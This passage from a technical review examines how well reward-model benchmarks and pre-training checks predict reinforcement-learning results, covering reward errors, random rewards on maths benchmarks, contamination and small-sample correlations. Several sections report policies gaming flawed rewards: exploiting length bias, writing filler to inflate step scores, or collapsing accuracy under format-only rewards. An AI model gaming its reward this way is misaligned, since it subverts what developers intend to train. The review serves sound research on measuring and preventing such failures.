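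A check on successful videos would not have predicted such a failure. When Liang and colleagues tested a version of Robo-Dopamine on unseen scenes, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the order of the frames. But on 400 real-robot attempts collected by Zhang and colleagues, Robo-Dopamine's AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.41, worse than guessing, so a check that included failed attempts could have predicted the problem.

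The comparison is less informative about whether Dream2Reward is better than other good reward models. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, and the only competitor they ran in this experiment was Robo-Dopamine. Robometer would have been a harder test, because its AUROC on the same 400 attempts was 0.93, close to Dream2Reward's 0.95. Zhang and colleagues compared all three on a real robot, using each to label a fixed set of recorded attempts for training. Success over 200 trials was 34.5% with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer and 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine. The sampling error on the 6.5-point lead over Robometer is about 9 points either way, so the two may be equally good.

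## Why some inaccurate rewards train well

A reward signal can misjudge many outputs and still train a policy well, because an error matters only if it changes which outputs the policy learns to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial by how they affect the growth of the true reward during training. (Noam Razin, who led the work on reward variance, is one of the authors.)

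### What determines an error's effect

The theory covers a single prompt with a finite set of outputs, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Each output $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the weights. During training the logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)A(y)\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

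where $A(y)$ is the output's score minus the policy's current average score. The sum covers the influence of other outputs with related features. If the features are unrelated and of length 1, only $\pi(y)A(y)$ remains. The effect of a wrong score then depends on whether it puts the output above the policy's average, and on how often the policy writes that output.

Shang and colleagues simulate a policy with five outputs. Its average true reward at the start is 0, so the initial push on each logit is simply probability times reward:

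| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Initial push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| Each of three bad ones | 15% | −1 | −0.15 |

Suppose the reward signal scores one of the bad outputs $-0.5$ instead of $-1$. The average score rises to 0.075, but the output is still below average, so the policy still learns to avoid it, only more slowly. Errors of this kind are usually benign, unless the output scored below average is the best one.

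An error on a very improbable output is also benign for a while. If a sixth, worthless output starts with a probability of one in a million and gets a score of 1, the initial push on its logit is only about a millionth. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a limited time, training with such an error produces nearly the same policy as training without it. But the starting probability that the proof requires shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. The result is therefore consistent with the previous section's example, in which rare overscored outputs dominated the optimal policy. A policy may take a very long time to reach that optimum, but it can get there sooner if the rare output shares features with outputs that are already becoming more common.

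### An error that speeds up training

With correct scores, the mediocre output gets a push eight times as large as the best output does. As the mediocre output becomes more likely, it takes probability from all the others, so the best output becomes less likely at first.

Now suppose the signal wrongly gives the mediocre output a score of $-1$. The average score is then $-0.9$, and only the best output is above it. This error helps only if training lasts long enough. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, following the exact gradient for 100 updates gives a true reward of about 0.7 with correct scores and 0.4 with the error. After 150 updates, the true reward is about 0.74 with correct scores and 0.87 with the error. By then the policy trained on correct scores is stuck on the mediocre output, while the policy trained with the error produces the best output about nine times in ten.

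Reward variance at the start would have suggested the opposite result, since it is 0.82 with correct scores and 0.19 with the error. Shang and colleagues explain that the variance under correct scores collapses later, once the policy writes almost only the mediocre output.

Their main theorem shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best output starts with probability $p_0$, training takes time of at least order $p_0^{-14/13}$ to come close to the highest true reward with correct scores, but at most order $p_0^{-1}$ with the error. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly, increasing by a factor of only 1.7 when $p_0$ is made a thousand times smaller. The theorem also assumes that the outputs have unrelated features. If the best and mediocre outputs are similar, learning one helps with the other, and a decent score for the mediocre output may even be necessary to reach the best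 one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay is even longer.

By the same argument, checking how the signal ranks the outputs can miss a harmful error. Suppose the output with a 50% probability is actually worth $-1$ but the signal scores it 0.8. The best output still scores highest, so a fully optimised policy would be perfect, but in practice training gets stuck on the bad output. Scoring a bad output above the best one is worse, because even unlimited training then leads to the wrong policy.

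An error's effect can change as the policy improves. When the average score is about 0, a bad output that scores 0.3 is above average, so training makes it more likely. Once the average passes 0.3, the same score makes it less likely. A harmless error on a rare output can also become harmful, as in the previous section's example.

### Partial credit can hold a policy back

Partial credit deliberately rewards mediocre outputs. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

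When the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the policy initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards usually worked. Llama and OLMo models showed similar patterns.

The starting probabilities don't fully predict the outcome. For some uneven pairs of constraints, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward, often because it almost never satisfied both at the start. Shang and colleagues cite other work that handles this case by starting with partial credit and later switching to full correctness.

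### Accuracy measures that forgive harmless errors

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which counts a pair as correct if

$$R(x,y^-)<\max\{R(x,y^+),\bar V(x)\}$$

Here $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ the worse one, and $\bar V(x)$ the average score of ten answers the policy writes to the same prompt. Suppose that average is 0.6, and the reward model gives the better answer 0.3 and the worse one 0.4. The order is wrong, but both scores are below the average, so training would discourage both answers and the measure doesn't count the mistake. This is too lenient if the better answer is excellent, because training would discourage something the policy should learn. A weighted version also gives less weight to pairs the policy is unlikely to write, but the weighting didn't consistently help.

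To test the measures, the researchers trained four small language models with RLOO on each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The table gives rank correlations between accuracy and the gain in true reward, calculated from the published averages and rounded to one decimal.

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
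|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

RewardBench 2 is a public test for reward models with its own prompts and answers. Accuracy on it was a much worse predictor of gains than accuracy on the training prompts, and the correlation was negative for three of the four policies. The most accurate reward model on RewardBench 2 produced the smallest gain for OLMo, and the least accurate produced the second largest. With only 13 reward models, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance, but a correlation of $-0.9$ is much less likely to be.

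Harm-aware accuracy improved the choice of reward model for both Llama policies, where the one it ranked highest was also the best. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost 22% of the largest possible gain, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy. For Qwen, the two measures were almost identical.

Neither ordinary accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy was enough to identify the most serious failure. The reward model internlm2-1.8B-reward ordered 82.8% of the training pairs correctly. It raised OLMo's true reward by 0.28, the largest gain from any of the 13 reward models, but lowered Llama-3.2-1B's by 1.95 and Qwen's by 0.97. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the original model's in under 1% of comparisons. Yet the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for Llama was 0.850, the same as that of a reward model that produced a normal gain. Ordinary accuracy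 on a fixed set of pairs can't predict such differences between policies because it doesn't depend on the policy.

### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In the cases so far, the reward still contained some information about quality. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that contained little or none. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

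| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Agreement with the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random, 1 or 0 with equal probability | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

This reward was less perverse than it looks, because the wrong answers were ones that the model itself often gave. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, and that giving one required some sound reasoning. That explanation does not apply to the random reward, whose expected correlation with correctness is zero.

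The gains didn't carry over to the Llama and OLMo model families, which mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with the random and wrong-answer rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards were clearly better on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy there by between $-0.4$ and $+4.5$ points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to *code reasoning*, in which the model writes Python code as part of its solution and predicts the output without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers and got 61% of them right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's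 accuracy by 21.6 points. OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so using code more often would probably lower its accuracy.

### Clipping, contamination and the starting model

A random reward can strengthen a habit because of *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far each token's probability can move on one batch. With a typical limit of 20%, a rewarded token that starts at 2% gets no further push beyond 2.4%, while one that starts at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random rewards can therefore push likely tokens up more freely than unlikely ones. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, although some runs still improved by chance.

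Later work supports part of this explanation. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on random rewards with clipping lowers entropy across many model families, so the policy concentrates on outputs that were already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also links clipping to entropy but questions whether clipping supplies a useful learning signal. The paper's alternative explanation is that a strong model gives few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

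In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, both rates were zero. This is strong evidence that Qwen had been trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

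Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains. But unlike the problems in MATH-500, the new ones are long calculations with awkward numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier gains came from memorised answers or from a problem-solving habit that happens to suit MATH-500.

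The starting score was also too low in some comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only returned it to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations, and the first discrepancy they list is in *Spurious Rewards*.

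Contamination can't be the full explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. The paper compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one saved shortly after training on more task-focused data began. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs.

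| Source of the stored answers | Average gain, earlier version (points) | Average gain, later version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later version gained more from the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference. But the gains varied widely between runs. With the earlier version's answers, one run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%. That run alone accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain, so the other runs must have gained little on average.

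In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so training could only have made existing skills easier to use. The best run is a generous measure because choosing it by test accuracy uses information about correctness that the random reward leaves out.

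*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy answer checkers, treats the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The original claim now holds only in a narrower form. Random rewards can raise scores if the policy already has a useful but underused behaviour, but the gain is unreliable across models and seeds. On MATH-500, contamination and a low starting score probably explain part of the gain. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, says that such gains may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

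### Teaching and bringing out

A reward *brings out* a behaviour when training makes the policy more likely to do something it can already do. It *teaches* when its scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the policy learns to tell them apart. Random rewards can only bring out existing behaviour. Correct rewards can do both, and Shao and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained it with correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language. The share kept rising under random rewards. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, correct rewards also raised the model's performance above their estimate of the best the untrained model could do.

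The boundary isn't sharp, because a correct reward can also reinforce only answers that the policy sometimes writes. Mao and colleagues found that two OLMo versions both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other.

A developer can estimate how much a reward's information contributes to a policy's improvement by training a second policy on random rewards with the same optimiser and budget. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while training it on random rewards raised the score by 21.4, so information about which answers were right added only 7.7 points.

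## How well tests made before training predict its result

To find out how often a test made before training misleads, researchers have to score many reward signals on the test, train a policy on each one, and compare the ranking by test score with the ranking by policy performance. A few examples of accurate rewards that train badly aren't enough to show this. Few researchers have made the comparison, because each extra reward signal requires at least one more training run.

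### Accuracy on public benchmarks

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues used one reward model in place of human preferences, treating its scores as the true reward, and made ten others by flipping different shares of the preference labels. They optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each of the ten, with best-of-$n$ sampling and with PPO, and measured how far the result fell short of optimising the true reward directly. Reward models that ranked answer pairs more accurately on RewardBench, a public test set, tended to do better. But the correlation was weak, and generally weaker for PPO than for best-of-$n$. Reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. This is discouraging because models that differ mainly in label noise should be among the easiest to rank.

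Rewording the test's prompts lowered the correlation, especially for PPO. Comparing more answers per prompt raised it, and for a fixed total number of answers, this helped more than adding prompts. The policy update depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a test with more of those comparisons should predict training better.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with training results among top reward models. The policies were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then ranked by human votes. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post on the same study, the maths benchmark predicted those votes best among the individual tests of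 correctness. RewardBench may still be useful for rejecting poor reward models, because comparing only the top ones removes most of the differences it could detect.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. The paper reports that these scores correlate highly with later performance, but mainly for best-of-$n$. For PPO the scores were a weaker guide, and the best reward model depended on the training set-up. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, gave advice consistent with this in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. He said that a company that only selects among answers or filters data can choose a reward model by its score in the relevant domain, but one that trains with reinforcement learning should copy the leading models' methods and build a reward model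 suited to its own policy. The correlation of $-0.9$ that Shang and colleagues found for OLMo, over 13 reward models, supports his caution.

Best-of-$n$ is easier to predict than PPO because it uses the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring answer among those the untrained policy writes. PPO also depends on the gaps between scores, and it moves the policy towards answers that no fixed test contains.

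### How much the choice of test pairs matters

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a maths test for the same 14 reward models. They used all 14 for best-of-64 selection. PPO took more compute, so they used only ten of the reward models to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and nine to train Llama3-8B-Instruct. They measured success by the share of MATH-500 problems solved.

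The table gives Pearson correlations for the ten reward models used with the Mistral policy, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Correlation with best-of-64 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's maths pairs: human solution against a wrong one from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Right and wrong GPT-4o solutions, each in three styles | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's rewriting of the human solution against one wrong solution from a random model | 0.98 | 0.86 |
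| Three right and three wrong solutions from various models, all nine pairs in the right order | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| The same six solutions, share of pairs in the right order | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Scores on RewardBench's maths pairs predict almost nothing about how well the trained policies do here, and length is a likely reason. The correct solutions, written by humans, average 219 tokens and the wrong ones are much longer, so a reward model can score well by preferring shorter answers. The small reward model oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b ordered 95% of the pairs correctly, but only 20% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step. Both policies ended up worst when trained on this reward model. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored only 66% on the original pairs but produced the best Mistral policy.

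The best correlation, 0.91, is probably too optimistic for a new set of reward models:

- It is the highest of the five in the table, and Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs in all.
- The tests and the trained policies' exam use the same MATH-500 problems, whereas Wen and colleagues found that changing the prompts weakens the correlation.
- The PPO results lie close together, between 26.0% and 30.2%. With 500 problems, each has a standard error of about 2 points, although using the same problems for every policy makes comparisons somewhat more precise.

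A test's correlation with PPO results also depends on which reward models are compared. For RewardBench's maths pairs, the correlation is 0.06 with the Mistral policy but 0.50 with the Llama policy, whose nine reward models included no process reward models. The last test in the table has a correlation of 0.91 for both policies, which is better evidence for it than either figure alone.

Kim and colleagues also propose a measure of over-optimisation. It compares a reward model's curve with the true one as best-of-$n$ sampling grows to 1,024 answers, and 0 means perfect agreement. Its correlation with PPO accuracy is $-0.87$ for the Mistral policy, but computing it requires scoring over 500,000 answers per reward model. Best-of-64 accuracy needs a sixteenth as many and has a correlation of 0.85 with PPO for both policies, so the over-optimisation measure adds little.

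They warn that designing a test to match this measure too closely makes it worse at predicting PPO results, and compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Their example is the drop in correlation from 0.91 to 0.86 (reported as $r^2$ falling from 0.83 to 0.74), but ten reward models are too few to establish a difference that small.

### A stronger link that rests on six reward models

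*Personalized RewardBench* (Qiyao Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with training results than those of earlier benchmarks. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick which of two good answers suits a particular user. The team used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A 32-billion-parameter judge model, told what each user wanted, scored the results. It gave the untrained policy 0.136.

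| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and results is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14. But with six reward models, a random ordering would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about one time in four. The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy trained the best policy, but the one with the lowest, not far above guessing, trained the second-best. Two reward models with accuracies around 66% left the policy worse than before training.

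Ma and colleagues also report values of 0.92 and 0.93 for NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top places. With six items, a benchmark could rank the best model first, reverse the order of the other five and still get an NDCG of 0.90.

In the table, the reward models' best-of-16 scores predict the PPO ranking much better than the benchmark does, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. A developer who can judge the policy's answers could learn more from a small best-of-16 experiment than from the benchmark, though this conclusion also rests on only six reward models.

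The judge is another source of uncertainty. It preferred the same answer as people in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but Gemini-3-Flash wrote the answers in each pair to differ clearly in how well they suited the user. The judge may have been less reliable on the answers the PPO policies learned to write, since those policies were far smaller models trained with no KL penalty.

### What a correlation over ten reward models can show

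A standard way to find the uncertainty of a correlation $r$ over $n$ reward models is to transform it with

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r=0.8$ and $n=10$, $z$ is 1.10 and the standard error 0.38. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which corresponds to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. The true correlation could therefore be too weak to help much or strong enough to replace most training runs.

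| Reward models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 14 | 0.47 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

By the same formula, the PPO correlation of 0.37 in *Personalized RewardBench* has an interval from about $-0.63$ to 0.91, though the formula makes intervals slightly too narrow for Spearman correlations. Ma and colleagues call their rankings statistically robust because each reward model's accuracy is known to within about 3 points. That margin depends on the number of test questions, so it measures how much the accuracies would change with other questions, but not how much the correlation would change with other reward models.

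Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes the reward models were sampled independently. Ma and colleagues' six models come from two families, and models in the same family may share training data and weaknesses.

Very small experiments can also exaggerate how badly a test predicts training. In a small study posted on a forum, the author compared three programs that extract the final answer from a model's solution to a school maths problem. Taking the last number in the text was the most faithful method, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed answers and false matches) of 0.938. Accepting the right number anywhere scored 0.813, and reading only a marked answer field scored 0.473. The author then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems with each method as the reward. The most faithful method produced the worst policy, with 32% of answers correct,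 compared with 46% and 48% for the other two and 46% without training.

These percentages come from 50 test problems and one training run per reward, so the gap between best and worst is eight problems. They are for answers built by choosing the most likely token at each step, but when tokens were sampled instead, the policy trained on the marked field came last of the three. The study is a reasonable warning that a good measure may be a poor reward, but it is very weak evidence about which extraction method to train on.

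### Tests that researchers validate against other tests

Some correlations are between two tests, with no policy trained. *Robo2Process* (2026) tests whether vision-language models understand robot manipulation, with questions such as whether the arm is moving, how far a step has advanced and which of two frames came first. Across 11 openly available models, scores on five kinds of question had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with accuracy in predicting rewards on another benchmark, RoboRewardBench. The correlation was 0.80 when two models trained on Robo2Process's data were added.

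RoboRewardBench measures how closely a model's predicted rewards match the labels on 2,831 recorded robot episodes. The correlation therefore shows that one fixed test predicts another. It doesn't show that either predicts what a policy learns, because the researchers trained no policy on these rewards. They suggest that the relationship is causal, but a generally more capable model would tend to do well on both tests even if it weren't. Most models also scored close to chance on three of the five kinds of question, so most of the variation must come from the other two, which are about whether the arm is moving and whether the attempt will succeed.

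An intervention in the same paper gives better evidence of cause, at least for reward prediction. Adding Robo2Process data and a calibration step to the training of a 4-billion-parameter reward model cut its average error on RoboRewardBench from 0.845 to 0.457. But on one subset, the error of an 8-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 0.996 to 1.018. The effect of these changes on a policy is unknown.

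The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that accurate estimates of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and that a reward may improve a policy without tracking progress. Another survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), points out that training results reflect the learning algorithm and the control system as well as the reward model. A study that trains policies with one algorithm can therefore validate a test only for that kind of training.

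### Spread and agreement on the policy's own outputs

Developers can approximate training conditions without a full training run by testing a signal on the prompts and policy they intend to use. During training, the reward model scores only that policy's answers to those prompts, so Razin and colleagues warn that its accuracy on other prompts and other models' answers may be misleading.

The cost of such tests varies widely:

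| Test | Outputs to generate | Labels of true quality | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of rewards within groups | Several per prompt, reusable | None | None |
| Agreement within groups, including best-of-$n$ | The same ones | One per output, reusable | None |
| Scores of competing failures | Enough to contain each kind of failure | The kind of outcome for each attempt | None |
| Repeated checks during training | New ones at every check | One per new output | One full run |
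| Short runs beside a ground-truth reward | All those that training needs | For the true reward and the final exam | At least two runs per seed |

Measuring the spread of the rewards is the easiest test, because it needs only the signal's own scores. Before training starts, it can reveal a reward that gives every attempt the same score, as the software-repair reward did. It can't show whether better attempts get higher scores, and a noisy signal may have a large spread. Razin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between reward variance and improvement, but they used only six reward models, so the confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.98. The spread also means something different under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. It may also vanish during training, as it had by step 800 with the most accurate judge in Xie and colleagues' study.

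Measuring agreement within groups of responses to the same prompt also shows whether the reward signal favors the better responses. The labels cost almost nothing when a program can check the answers. When people must judge them, labeling is the main expense, but the developer can reuse the labels for every reward signal tested on the same policy. If answers are marked only right or wrong, prompts that the policy always or never gets right provide no comparisons. Testing step scores requires many continuations from each next step being compared.

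Best-of-$n$ selection directly tests the highest-scoring outputs, which optimisation will push the policy towards. An average over all pairs doesn't show how good those outputs are. In the earlier example, half the outputs were right and one in a thousand was a failure that scored higher than any right answer. The highest-scoring of 64 outputs is one of these failures about 6% of the time, so the true success rate rises from 50% to about 94%. With 1,024 outputs, it is a failure 64% of the time, and success falls to about 36%. A curve of true success against $n$ would show this rise and fall, which can't be seen from the correlation of 0.99.

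Best-of-$n$ still misses outputs that the starting policy almost never writes. It also can't detect the effect of how widely the scores spread, or bad credit for individual steps. If a developer plans to add up step scores, best-of-$n$ should select by those totals, but the totals may look harmless until training has taught the policy to write filler.

### Scores of competing failures

A reward signal can also agree well with reference values on average but wrongly score one important kind of failure, because the average includes many failures that are easy to score. Luo and colleagues' check avoids this by comparing the scores for each kind of outcome over a few hundred attempts, but people first have to know which failures to label.

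Collecting more ordinary attempts may not supply them. Liang and colleagues found few examples of several important failures in a natural sample of robot attempts, so they built a test of 1,117 real-robot videos with a separate set of comparisons for each problem:

- The robot moves in the right way but the movement has no effect.
- The robot puts the object in the wrong place or breaks another condition of the task.
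- The robot achieves a condition and later undoes it.
- The camera view doesn't show whether the robot succeeded.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and other evaluators. The best could rank complete attempts well enough to choose or filter them. But their scores during an attempt tracked elapsed time more closely than progress on the task, and none indicated when the view needed to judge the attempt was missing. Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a policy optimises against a reward model, the more faithful the model needs to be. A model good enough to choose between finished videos may therefore be unsafe as a dense reward.

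A developer can start with such a list, but it can't cover failures nobody has thought of, and its comparisons come from other robots and policies. To predict which outcomes will become more common during training, the developer still has to measure how often the current policy produces each one and how the signal scores it.

### Checks during training and short runs

Gradient tests come closer to the policy update, but in Singh and colleagues' experiments they did not detect the damage from a high reward weight and could not reliably predict gains of one or two points. A developer has to train the policy to see what happens over many updates.

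Repeating the agreement test on fresh outputs during training shows whether the signal still agrees with the reference values on what the policy now writes. In the idealised case described earlier, training should stop when the correlation on those outputs reaches zero, but small samples make that point hard to locate. With 200 labelled outputs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a slow decline of two or three points is hard to detect.

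Checks must also be frequent. In the forum study, another run rewarded only the answer's format. At the first check, after 20 steps, correct formatting had risen from 44% to 97%, but accuracy had already fallen from 23% to 6%. In Cheng and colleagues' failed run on Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful pattern appeared within the five updates before the collapse. The labels also have to cover harmful outcomes, because a check on success alone would have missed the robots that opened more wrong drawers while succeeding more often.

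Short training runs measure a reward signal's usefulness most directly. The developer trains the same starting policy on the candidate signal and on a ground-truth reward, with the same budget of tokens or time, and compares the true results. The budget has to include the continuations or judge calls that produce the reward. The ground-truth run shows how much the policy could have learned with that budget. A third run on random rewards is also a useful comparison.

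One training run per signal is rarely enough to compare two signals. If the difference between them varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 2 points, estimating the average difference to within about 1 point takes 16 seeds, or 32 runs. Five runs per signal can reveal a severe failure but not a small improvement.

A short run can also favour the wrong signal. In Shang and colleagues' simulation, correct scores were well ahead after 100 updates and behind after 150. In the PAPO experiments, the policy trained on the judge's score alone was still improving before its solutions began to lengthen at about step 300, so a run that ended before then would have shown no sign of the later collapse.

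Developers who need a learned reward because they have no ground truth can run the comparison only on tasks with checkable answers or in a simulator, and have to assume that the ranking carries over to their own task. Wen and colleagues found that even rewording the prompts weakens the link between a test's results and those of PPO, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.
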